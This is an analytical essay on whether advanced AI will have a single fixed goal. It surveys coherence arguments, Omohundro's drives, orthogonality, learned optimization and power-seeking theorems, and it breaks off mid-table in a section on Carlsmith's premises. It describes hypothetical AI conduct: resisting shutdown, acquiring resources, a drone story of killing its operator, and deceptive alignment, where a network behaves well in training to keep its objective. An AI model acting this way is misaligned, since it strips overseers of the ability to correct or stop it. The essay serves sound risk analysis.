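A week earlier, nostalgebraist had asked why so many writers on AI risk take this structure for granted. Their usual picture combines several assumptions:

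- The AI has a single final goal.
- The goal is a fixed part of the AI, and nothing that happens inside the AI will ever change it.
- The AI's outermost process optimizes for that goal, or at least the AI behaves as if it did.
- That process decides which of the AI's abilities to use, and how.
- The abilities pursue narrower aims, such as winning a chess game, and these account for the AI's skill. The outer goal exists in addition to them.
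- Control runs one way, from the outer goal to the abilities.

*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) illustrates the design with a few lines of code for a machine like AIXI. The planner and the utility function are separate parts, so an engineer could replace the utility function without changing the planner.

People became capable without having a single fixed goal. A person can win a chess tournament, use the prize money to rent a car and drive it to the shop for milk, without a permanent goal that directs their life. People's goals also mature as they learn. A child who loves spaceships at eight may love aerospace engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty. A wrapper-mind that started with the child's goal would acquire the adult's abilities but still use them to pursue spaceships as the child understood them.

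The difference matters because people can sometimes argue each other out of a bad aim. In nostalgebraist's view, a superintelligence without a wrapper would still be bad for humanity, because humans would no longer be the dominant species, but a wrapper-mind would be far worse.

Humans show that human-level competence doesn't require a fixed goal. Machines might still acquire one, perhaps because of how people train them or because they become much more capable than humans. The programs that play Go and chess by search do have a wrapper, but their programmers put it there, and nostalgebraist notes that the networks play quite well without the search. So if wrapper-minds are likely, some pressure must produce them.

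### A money pump in cents

One proposed pressure toward a single fixed goal is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose an agent has an apple and a dollar. It prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, each by enough to pay a cent for the swap. A trader sells it a cherry for the apple and a cent, then a banana for the cherry and a cent, then an apple for the banana and a cent. The agent now has an apple again, but only 97 cents. After 33 rounds, it has an apple and one cent.

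No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give the cherry a higher number than the apple, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the apple a higher number than the banana. If the agent had ranked bananas first, cherries second and apples last, the trader could have earned only two cents before the agent had its favorite fruit and stopped trading.

Philosophers call this a *money pump*. The agent's strategy is *dominated*, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) would leave it better off in some way and worse off in none.

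Many writers on AI risk conclude from examples like this that any agent must either act as if it maximized expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. They expect a very capable AI to look like an expected-utility maximizer because it would notice that it was wasting resources and stop. Omohundro's 2008 paper on AI drives contains an early version of this coherence argument.

### What the theorems prove

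The best-known result here is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It concerns *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
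- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

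Money pumps are arguments that an agent should satisfy the axioms. They are separate from this theorem, which does not involve traders or losses. The fruit example supports only part of transitivity.

Other results do involve losses, but they are too weak to support the coherence argument. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. It then spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. This guaranteed loss, called a *Dutch book*, shows that an agent's probabilities should be consistent, but it doesn't restrict what the agent wants. The complete class theorem does connect dominated strategies with expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

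An agent can also have consistent preferences without having a fixed goal. It could satisfy all four axioms on Monday with one utility function and on Tuesday with another. nostalgebraist complained that the debate about whether AIs would become consistent had assumed that their preferences would stay the same over time.

### Shah's twitching robot

The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, objects that being an expected-utility maximizer is no restriction on behavior at all. Take any agent and write down its *policy*, the rule that determines what it does after each possible history. Then define a utility function like this:

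U(h, a) = 1 if the policy chooses action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent earns 1 at every step, which is the most anyone could earn, so it maximizes this function perfectly. (If some actions can end the game early, the function also has to give 0 for every step after a deviation. Otherwise the agent might earn more by deviating and lasting longer.)

A robot that twitches at random counts as an expected-utility maximizer. If it twitches left, left and right, some utility function ranks that sequence above every other. Nobody can money-pump the robot, but it isn't pursuing anything. The same is true of an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Such an agent could even have an excellent model of the world that had no influence on its actions.

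The trick works because Shah lets utility depend on the whole history of events. If utility depended only on which fruit the agent ended up with, trading in circles would be a waste. But the theorem applies whether outcomes are whole histories or final states, so it can't show that an AI will care about the state of the world rather than about, say, twitching.

Shah expects people to build goal-directed AI, but he argues that the reasons for expecting this have to come from facts about the builders and their methods. He also expects most machines that consult an explicit utility function to be goal-directed, because a function that fits inside a machine must be fairly simple.

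In a later discussion of Shah's essay, a critic replied that training would eliminate these odd preferences, because reinforcement learning scores an agent on what happens later, and an agent that pays to go in circles would score badly. Another participant answered that this is a perfectly good reason to expect an AI to care about outcomes, but it is an extra premise, which is what Shah had been asking for. The premise is reasonable, since developers already reward models for results that a program can check. But it makes the case for expecting goal-directed AI depend on how developers train it.

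### Grace's pull towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that any behavior fits some utility function. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back has spent money to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. Grace objects that coherence can make some kinds of behavior more likely without making any kind impossible. Whether coherence puts pressure on an agent also depends on its actual preferences, which may differ from the ones an observer could invent for it.

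Suppose two cars are parked with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The two parked cars look the same to an observer, but the second is much more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace's more practical example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and can go only in the evenings. The assistant probably wants the user to have both a good membership and more money but weighs the two inconsistently from one purchase to the next, though it may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. If it is weighing them inconsistently, its own preference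 for saving money gives it a reason to change.

This pressure could act in three ways. An agent might correct its own inconsistencies. Its designers, or a process that selects successful agents, might make it more consistent. Or consistent agents might outcompete less consistent ones.

The pressure toward consistent preferences could produce an agent that wants some elaborate series of twitches, but Grace thinks this is unlikely. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen will probably settle on about twelve rather than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It will want much the same things as before but pursue them more forcefully, because it wastes less effort working against itself.

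Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. People have been inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years, even in simple experiments. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both decisions are about whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. They differ only in what happens in the other 89% of cases, which shouldn't affect the choice under the independence axiom.

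Grace also concedes that an inconsistent agent might not want to reform by its own standards, and that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

This is a good argument that agents with preferences will tend to become less wasteful, but it gives little reason to expect a fixed goal. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no internal reason to stop, although its owner may object when it spends $15 on a Tuesday for a ball the owner thinks is worth less than $13. The argument also doesn't imply that a separate component stores the goal. A network could become more consistent through small changes to millions of weights without ever containing an identifiable utility function.

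### Thornley and the missing preference

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the coherence argument fails at an earlier step. He denies that any theorem shows an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a dominated strategy. He mainly disputes the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

Suppose someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they valued the two exactly equally, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. It probably wouldn't, and in that case they aren't indifferent but have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps.

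An agent with a gap in its preferences can lose money. If it owns the egg, it might swap it for the album, since it doesn't prefer either. It might then pay $1 to swap the album back for the egg, since a $1 difference doesn't make it prefer the album. It would end up with the same egg and a dollar less. Unlike in the fruit example, its preferences don't require either trade. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping the egg for the album, it would refuse to pay a dollar to get the egg back, because that would leave it worse off than if it had kept the egg.

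The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided the agent can foresee the possible trades. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule would make it choose against its preferences only if the rule excluded B for being worse than A and left C, which is worse than B. But then both options are worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this wouldn't have given up A.

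Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who published a book of money-pump arguments in 2022, objects that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Once the egg is no longer free, the fact that it used to be is no reason to refuse it. Thornley replies that this may be a fair standard for rationality, but the question is what advanced AIs will do, and a machine with a good memory could easily follow the rule Gustafsson objects to. Thornley seems to be right, because a prediction about AI needs a reason to think that machines won't use such a rule, and a theory of ideal rationality doesn't provide one.

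Other critics pointed out that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has turned down the egg for the album, it acts as if it preferred the album to the egg plus a fee. Thornley accepts that an agent could end up acting as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down enough options, but says this might take a very long time or never happen.

Shah thought the supposed errors Thornley had documented were less serious than Thornley claimed. He argued that English summaries of theorems often leave out an assumption, and that theorems of the disputed kind do exist for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. He also gave a short proof that an agent willing to pay for each trade around a cycle of options can be money-pumped. By the end, the two largely agreed on the mathematics. Circular preferences are exploitable, but no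 theorem they discussed shows that an agent must have a preference between every pair of options.

An agent may also have practical reasons to leave gaps in its preferences. Comparing every pair of options takes computing power, and an agent that fills its gaps carelessly may create a circle of preferences, which really is exploitable. A committee whose members all have a veto also has gaps, because it won't swap A for B or B for A when members disagree about which is better.

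One critic challenged Thornley to describe a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. In 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, meaning the time before somebody shuts the agent down. Such an agent has no preference between a short future and a long one, so no ordinary utility function can represent everything it wants. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. He argues that it could still be useful, but a proof about an ideal agent doesn't show that training would produce one.

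### The werewolf and the switch

Even an agent that starts out with changing goals might have reasons to fix them in place. In a familiar story, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. An AI with a fixed utility function would refuse to change it for the same kind of reason. nostalgebraist accepts this argument but points out that it can't explain where the fixed utility function came from.

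Rob Bensinger of MIRI begins his explanation with unstable goals. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon, and the werewolf wants very different things. If Alice turns on a switch and the werewolf turns it off, both waste effort. Alice has a reason to cure herself or chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has similar reasons to restrain Alice. They might also agree to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both versions of Alice want her future to be stable, but they disagree about whose goal should prevail.

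Bensinger also quotes Yudkowsky's account of how a paperclip maximizer might arise, which involves no goal stack and no goal that people wrote in. In this account, nobody builds the system for a paperclip factory. It begins as a messy research system of neural networks that modify parts of themselves, and its programmers keep patching the misbehavior they notice. It settles into the "convergent shape" of an agent with a utility function only late in development, with a goal that grew out of some training signal.

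The werewolf argument depends on several premises about the agent:

1. Its current goals concern the future, so it minds what a later version of itself will do.
2. It can predict how its goals will change.
3. It can control its later self or make a binding deal with it.
4. It doesn't already want its goals to remain open to change.

Ordinary adults often fail to meet the last condition. Many people hope that experience will improve their values, and would refuse a pill that locked in their current ones. Someone who is unsure what is right has especially good reason to refuse. A machine could have this attitude too, but developers can't assume it will.

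An AI without a fixed goal might also build a separate machine that has one, because such a machine would get things done efficiently. Some participants in the debate consider this the main danger. It is certainly possible, but the AI would first have to choose a goal it was willing to hand over permanently, which would be a huge risk for an agent still working out what it wants.

### Values that depend on the situation

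Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks a learning system picks up many values because they were useful in the situations it met during training. Different situations bring out different values, and the mixture changes with experience. He rejects the idea that an agent must have one set of true values hidden inside it. His view is close to *shard theory*, in which an agent's values are many context-dependent influences on its decisions.

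Pope uses moral philosophy as an example. Someone has everyday values like "don't steal" and "be nice", which don't help much in deciding which charity to support. Classical utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total happiness, gives an answer, but it also has implications for stealing, where the old values already worked well. The person then weighs the theory against those values, and might restrict it to questions about charity, revise it to respect rules, or reject it altogether. If they keep some version of it, they have added a new value because it served the old ones.

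This is an alternative to Bensinger's picture because it gives an agent a reason to let its goals change. But Pope does not entirely reject utility functions. He says that if the parts of such a system were intelligent enough, they should agree on a joint policy that could not be changed to benefit one part without making another worse off. The whole system would then act as though it had a utility function.

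So Bensinger and Pope might predict similar behavior from a very capable agent in familiar situations. They disagree about whether the compromise between its values is permanent. If Alice and the werewolf merge into an agent that always pursues the same compromise, that agent is a wrapper-mind. In Pope's view, the compromise can change when the agent meets something new. A permanent compromise would have to cover situations the agent has not yet encountered, which seems difficult to arrange while the agent is still learning.

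The werewolf argument gives a reason to expect steadier behavior from agents that can foresee and control their own changes, but it doesn't show that the steadiness must come from a goal stored in one place. An agent whose goals shift isn't necessarily safe either, because resources are useful for most of the things it might want next.

### Training in varied environments

Thane Ruthenis defends the fixed goal with an argument about how developers produce AI. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* accepts that intelligence by itself needn't lead to such a goal, but contends that training pushes agents towards one. Let R be the training target, such as winning a race. The argument goes like this:

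1. Training changes an agent whenever it does badly at R, so it tends towards agents that need less correction.
2. In a simple environment, habits are enough. A calculator doesn't need a goal to do arithmetic.
3. In varied and unfamiliar environments, any set of habits, or any substitute goal, will eventually come apart from R.
4. The agent can then keep doing well only if it represents R explicitly and works out what R requires in each new situation.
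5. Sometimes the agent has barely enough resources to succeed. Any other goal is then a distraction, so training removes it.

The outcome is an agent that pursues only R, and pursues it as hard as it can.

Training in varied environments can expose differences between R and a substitute goal. Suppose the substitute leads to the same behavior as R in 99% of environments. The chance that 1,000 independently chosen environments all fail to expose the difference is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. But if the behavior differs in only one environment in 100,000, that chance is about 99%. Developers therefore can't assume that their training includes the rare cases that matter.

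The main reply in the discussion is that Ruthenis has merged two questions. One is what structure the trained agent has, and the other is what it is aimed at. Take a model that developers reward for writing programs that pass their tests. At least four kinds of agent could do well:

| Structure | Aimed at passing the tests | Aimed at something else |
|---|---|---|
| A single fixed goal | It wants its programs to pass. | It wants something else, and passing the tests helps it for now. |
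| Many context-dependent tendencies | Its habits jointly favor whatever passes. | Its habits favor tidy code, which usually passes. |

The tests can't distinguish between these agents if all four pass. Ruthenis answered that an agent that works out what R is and decides to pursue it has in effect become an R-pursuer. The critic disagreed, because that agent will abandon R as soon as R stops being useful to it. This seems right, and it matters a great deal for what the agent does after training. But the objection is to step 4's conclusion about the agent's aim, and an agent that pretends to care about R for the sake of something else may still be a wrapper-mind.

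The critic objects to the structural conclusion, arguing that an agent could adapt to new environments without a permanent outer goal. It might have a general ability to devise new strategies and use it when needed to pursue whichever of its values the situation brings out. Human planning works roughly this way. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they can also use their ability to plan to write a novel or train for a marathon.

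A further reply to *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a simpler example. A network might learn to move right whenever it detects a circle, because this earned reward during training. The reward explains why the network has this habit, but the network doesn't refer to the reward when it moves. Storing an aim like "win this game of Go" may also take less space in the network than representing the whole reward function and working out that winning is the way to earn reward.

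Ruthenis then revised the argument. In the revised version, a generally intelligent agent must be able to invent strategies for situations it has never seen, and training has to improve this ability step by step. Training can do that only by rewarding strategies that serve some purpose, and the purpose will be whatever the training rewards. Training that isn't clearly directed at some goal therefore won't produce general intelligence.

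The critic answered with cases where the agent's own behavior limits what training can teach it. In the video game CoastRunners, a boat may learn to score points by circling in a lagoon. The points reinforce the circling, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and rarely learns anything from finishing. In a hypothetical case, developers take a copy of MuZero that plays good chess and start rewarding it only for sending its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns. Because MuZero has learned to protect its king, its search never reaches a position that earns the new reward, so the reward has no effect.

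These examples show that an agent may not adopt the goal its developers intended, but they don't refute the revised argument. As Ruthenis points out, the second agent also stops improving. An agent that circles before winning each race might keep the habit, but training that rewards only winning wouldn't push it to make the circles more elaborate, because skills develop where they are rewarded.

The weak step is the inference from "training rewards skill at R" to "the agent is organized around R". Problem-solving skills transfer to other goals. A child who learns to plan to please a teacher can later use the same skill to avoid homework. Training on many tasks might therefore improve a general ability to plan while leaving the agent with a loose collection of aims, especially if the tasks reward different things.

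Ruthenis claims only that training moves agents toward being wrapper-minds, and allows that they may stop halfway, as humans did. This modest claim is plausible for agents that developers train hard on one consistent target across many environments. It is much less convincing for a chatbot trained to predict all kinds of text, follow some instructions, refuse others and write working code, because there is no single R to organize it around.

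## What each risk argument assumes about architecture

We can check whether each risk argument depends on AI built around explicit goals by removing four assumptions one at a time: that the system has an explicit goal, that the goal is fixed, that the system searches explicitly over plans, and that its knowledge is built by hand. If the argument's conclusion still follows without an assumption, the argument doesn't depend on it.

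An argument can pass this test and still have some other false premise. An argument that fails still has some value, because somebody may yet build the kind of machine it describes.

### Written goals and literal wishes

Yudkowsky's early work looks like the best case for the dependence claim. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed an AI whose decisions start from *supergoals*, which it values for their own sake. It values subgoals only for what they lead to. In his example, action A leads to a future worth 23.75, and not doing A leads to one worth 8.94, so A is worth the difference, 14.81. An event with an 83% chance of leading to A is worth 83% of that, about 12.3.

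This resembles a goal stack, but Yudkowsky told readers not to worry about the "classical-AI look" of his diagrams. A box labeled "Goal B" could stand for a mass of memories and experiences. He also thought that a machine with enough computing power could drop subgoals and judge every action by its effect on the supergoals. The machine could learn from observation which actions lead to which results, so nobody would have to program that in.

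Yudkowsky's safeguards depend on architecture more than his warnings do. To teach an AI good supergoals, programmers have to be able to find where the AI keeps them, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can point to a single level of the human mind where the supergoals are. If AI turns out to be like the human mind in this respect, the danger remains but these safeguards may not work.

The literal wish-granter argument, by contrast, assumes an explicit, fixed goal, but not explicit search or hand-built knowledge. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a condition set by its user comes true. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user asks for her to be far from its center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump makes no plans and has no knowledge, but it needs an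 explicit goal because it does nothing until somebody enters a condition. The goal must also be fixed, because a pump that could adjust the condition to fit what the user meant would save the mother.

In 2001 Yudkowsky had called such stories "mostly anthropomorphic". One of his examples was an AI that turns the solar system into computers because somebody asked it to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He pointed out that the story alarms people because they already know such an act would be unfriendly. He wrote that if an AI fully understood what they know, its designers might not need to compromise.

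A more recent story replaces the wish with a score. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. It killed the operator who kept vetoing its strikes, and when it started losing points for that, it destroyed the operator's communication tower instead. He later said that this was a thought experiment and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story requires only training that rewards the wrong thing, not an explicit goal that the finished drone consults.

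### Omohundro's drives

Loosemore's Gobbling Psychopath comes from Omohundro, who defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains the drives with a chess-playing robot:

- A change to the robot's software affects every game it will ever play, so it has a strong reason to improve itself, and to study itself carefully before it does.
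- Its future versions will modify themselves too. It therefore has a reason to state its goals clearly, even if its designers buried them somewhere in an algorithm.
- Inconsistent preferences waste resources, so it has a reason to turn them into a utility function.
- With a different utility function it might stop playing chess, so it protects the one it has.
- It can't play chess while it is switched off, so it resists.
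- Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it tries to get more of them.

Omohundro says it doesn't matter whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. This is fair for self-protection and acquiring resources. A robot with no stored goal could still resist being switched off if it reliably steered towards playing chess and could foresee that the off switch would stop it from playing. It wouldn't need a fixed goal either, since a robot that wavered between chess and checkers would have to stay on to play either game.

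Omohundro predicts that advanced systems will modify themselves to have explicit utility functions. This prediction is the only part of his argument that the capability claim could seriously weaken. If explicit goals made a system less intelligent, an intelligent system would have a good reason not to adopt them. But the record of systems like MuZero suggests that explicit goals aren't the obstacle to generality. A bigger problem for the prediction is that the coherence theorems behind it are weaker than he assumed.

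Omohundro's claim about systems "of any design" is also limited by his definition of an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. Even some systems that fit this definition lack the drives he describes. A chess program has an explicit, fixed goal and searches through millions of positions, but it doesn't resist being shut down, because its world model contains only a chessboard.

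How far ahead the goal extends also matters. Suppose a robot cares about the next 1,000 games and expects to win 90% of them. A 1% chance that somebody will switch it off before it starts reduces its expected wins by 9. If it can block the switch by giving up one game, it should, because that reduces its expected wins by only 0.9. If it cares only about the next game, the same 1% chance reduces its expected wins by 0.009, so giving up that game to block the switch would make no sense.

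### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Philosopher Nick Bostrom turned these ideas into two theses. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines the *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Under this thesis, a brilliant machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

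The orthogonality thesis holds under all four removals because it is only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom even allows for a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires. Under the thesis, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of counting grains of sand, but this doesn't imply that anyone is likely to build one. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be difficult in practice.

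*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. It lets us predict how possible minds would behave, even if their final goals differ. Bostrom's version resembles Omohundro's drives, and the test gives similar results. An agent has to foresee the consequences of its actions, but it doesn't need a separate planning component or a stored goal to do so.

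One intermediate aim is keeping the final goal unchanged, but Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might change its goal to convince others that it will keep a promise, or because it wants to become more compassionate. It might also delete part of its goal to save storage space if that part is very unlikely to matter. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are. An AI that was equally unsure of its goals might let them drift too.

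### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct it like this:

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk (roughly, a risk of human extinction).

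Müller and Cannon accept premise 1 if it refers to *general intelligence*, the kind people have but more of it. They accept premise 2 if it refers to *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at achieving a given goal. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. A general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do, and might revise them. A purely instrumental one might never escape human control. AlphaGo is already superhuman at Go, and Müller and Cannon ask how such a program would come to consider anything beyond the board.

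In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose a paperclip maximizer evaluates whether to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it will nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might offer the maximizer 10¹⁷ paperclips to switch to protecting ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

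Müller and Cannon also object that the AI in these stories can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning" but never "killing all humans has negative utility". Häggström answers that the AI can consider both thoughts. But if "utility" means games of Go won, the second is false, all else being equal, and a very intelligent machine is good at rejecting false statements.

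Häggström is right about a machine with a single fixed goal, but his reply, unlike the rest of the argument, depends on the machine having such a goal. An agent with several loosely connected values has no single standard for judging a new value, so reflection could well change what it pursues. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore much stronger against the paperclip maximizer if its mind is more like a person's.

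To conclude that there is no danger, though, Müller and Cannon would also have to show that reflection leads to safe conclusions. People reflect on ethics and still reach terrible ones. A machine can also get out of control without reflecting on its goals. It needs a world model that covers more than a Go board, and many AI agents now have one. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A reader of their online summary, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, added that few people who worry about AI believe premise 1 as stated, since most think superintelligent AI might escape human control, not that it definitely would.

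### From programmed goals to goals that emerge in training

According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, Yudkowsky later said he meant the paperclip maximizer as an example of a goal that arises inside the AI and looks arbitrary to people, such as making tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips. Many people had taken it to be a factory machine with careless instructions. In the account that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky calls that version silly and a distortion of his example.

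But critics who read it the other way had decent reasons. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like maximizing paperclips than one with human-like values, which makes more sense if programmers choose the goal. The same page that corrects the misunderstanding also includes the conclusion that a dependably safe AI would have to be "programmed explicitly with human values" or with the ability to infer them.

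Deep learning made the version of the argument with a programmed goal less plausible. Yudkowsky now advises people to avoid stories about genies that do what you asked but not what you wanted. He says he wrote such stories when it seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences, but that nobody now knows how to make a superintelligence pursue any particular wish. Others reply that developers may yet learn to do this, and that getting the wish right would then matter a great deal.

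*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, is the standard statement of the newer argument. Training searches for a network that scores well on some objective. That network might itself be an optimizer, which searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own. The two objectives could favor the same behavior throughout training and different behavior afterward. The paper also describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its objective.

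Hubinger and colleagues' argument comes closer to the old architecture than Omohundro's does, because they define an optimizer as a system that searches using an objective represented explicitly inside it. A network without an explicit goal or explicit search falls outside their definition. But the network learns both its goal and its knowledge, so Loosemore's complaints about hand-building don't apply.

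Work on *goal misgeneralization* drops these requirements. The term covers any system that stays competent in a new situation but steers towards something its developers didn't intend. For example, a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end learned to run to the end, even when the coin was elsewhere. The concept still applies after all four removals because its definition refers only to behavior. However, it gives less reason to expect catastrophe, because an agent can have a bad habit like this one without scheming to escape.

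In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, center their case on learned goals. They stress that developers grow modern AI rather than craft it and won't get what they train for. In one of their analogies, evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with almost no energy. The book's argument depends little on whether goal stacks are workable, so a critic would do better to ask whether the strange preferences that come out of training will be strong and persistent enough to matter, and whether developers can correct them first.

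### Whether chatbots undercut the older argument

Chatbots usually understand what people mean. If somebody asks one how to get their mother out of a burning building, it won't suggest blowing up the gas main. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this should change people's minds about the older case for AI risk. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had often emphasized how hard it would be to specify human values, but GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people.

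Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but doubted that anyone could make it care about them. Barnett answered that people now had something that judged outcomes in a human-like way, and that they could use it as part of an AI's goal. He said he hadn't accused Yudkowsky and the others of predicting stupid machines.

There are really three separate problems here:

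- getting an AI to understand what people value;
- getting a usable standard that ranks outcomes roughly as people would;
- getting an AI to pursue that standard.

Chatbots largely understand what people mean, which Yudkowsky never thought would be the obstacle. Developers have also made a good deal of progress on the standard, and this weakens the older argument. Bensinger's reply to people like Loosemore assumed that programmers would have to write the goal before the machine was clever enough to help. *Varieties of Doom* makes a similar point against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, predicting that AIs will probably understand the goals people give them before they become superintelligent. Bostrom had allowed that an AI might understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else. But if AIs understand early enough, developers can use that understanding to set the goal.

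A standard that works in conversation could still fail when a powerful planner searches for ways to score well on it. Suppose a chatbot that judges plans gives top marks to one terrible plan in 100,000. It would seem almost perfect to anyone who tried a few hundred examples. But a planner that went through 10 million terrible plans would find about 100 that got top marks, and it would have no reason to avoid them.

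Chatbots give us the least evidence about the problem of getting an AI to pursue the standard. They mostly behave as though they care about what users want, which is encouraging, but an AI with other goals might behave the same way for as long as doing so served those goals. Evidence from chatbots therefore weakens the argument about written wishes considerably, but weakens the argument about learned goals only somewhat.

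### Retargetable decision-makers

Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli tried to prove something like instrumental convergence without assuming a perfectly rational agent. Their 2022 paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, concerns any system whose choices depend on an adjustable setting, such as the reward it trains on. A system is *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

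Suppose an AI can reach five outcomes, one that requires it to accept shutdown and four that require it to stay on. There are 120 ways to assign the values 1 to 5 to these outcomes, one value to each. An AI that picks the best outcome accepts shutdown in 24 of these assignments and stays on in the other 96. An AI that picks the worst outcome gives the same split, since each outcome is equally likely to be the worst. An AI that picks at random from the outcomes worth at least 3 also gives this split on average.

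The general result compares two sets of outcomes, A and B. If every setting that makes the system favor A has at least n rearranged versions that make it favor B, with no overlap between them, then settings that favor B outnumber those that favor A by at least n to one. In the example, n is 4.

The theorem requires no explicit goal, fixed goal, search or hand-built knowledge. It applies equally to STRIPS and neural networks, as long as people can direct the system toward many different outcomes. It is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only goal-stack machines have an incentive to avoid shutdown.

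But the theorem counts settings, and developers don't pick settings at random. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments, compares this kind of reasoning to worrying about airplane windows. If a plane has 50 windows that can each be open or closed, only about one arrangement in 10¹⁵ has them all closed, yet planes routinely take off that way because people make sure of it. Turner and Tadepalli have shown that avoiding shutdown is common among the possible settings, but whether it is common among trained systems depends on what training selects for and how well developers can check the result.

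Garfinkel's other main point is an objection to scenarios in which a single machine suddenly leaps ahead of everyone. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he describes progress as a gradual increase in the share of tasks that AI can do, alongside a trend towards more general individual systems. If that continues, developers will probably see milder versions of a problem before the worst ones. This objection applies regardless of the machine's architecture.

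### Carlsmith's premises

Philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the case into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from 2021. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. He gave a probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
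|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
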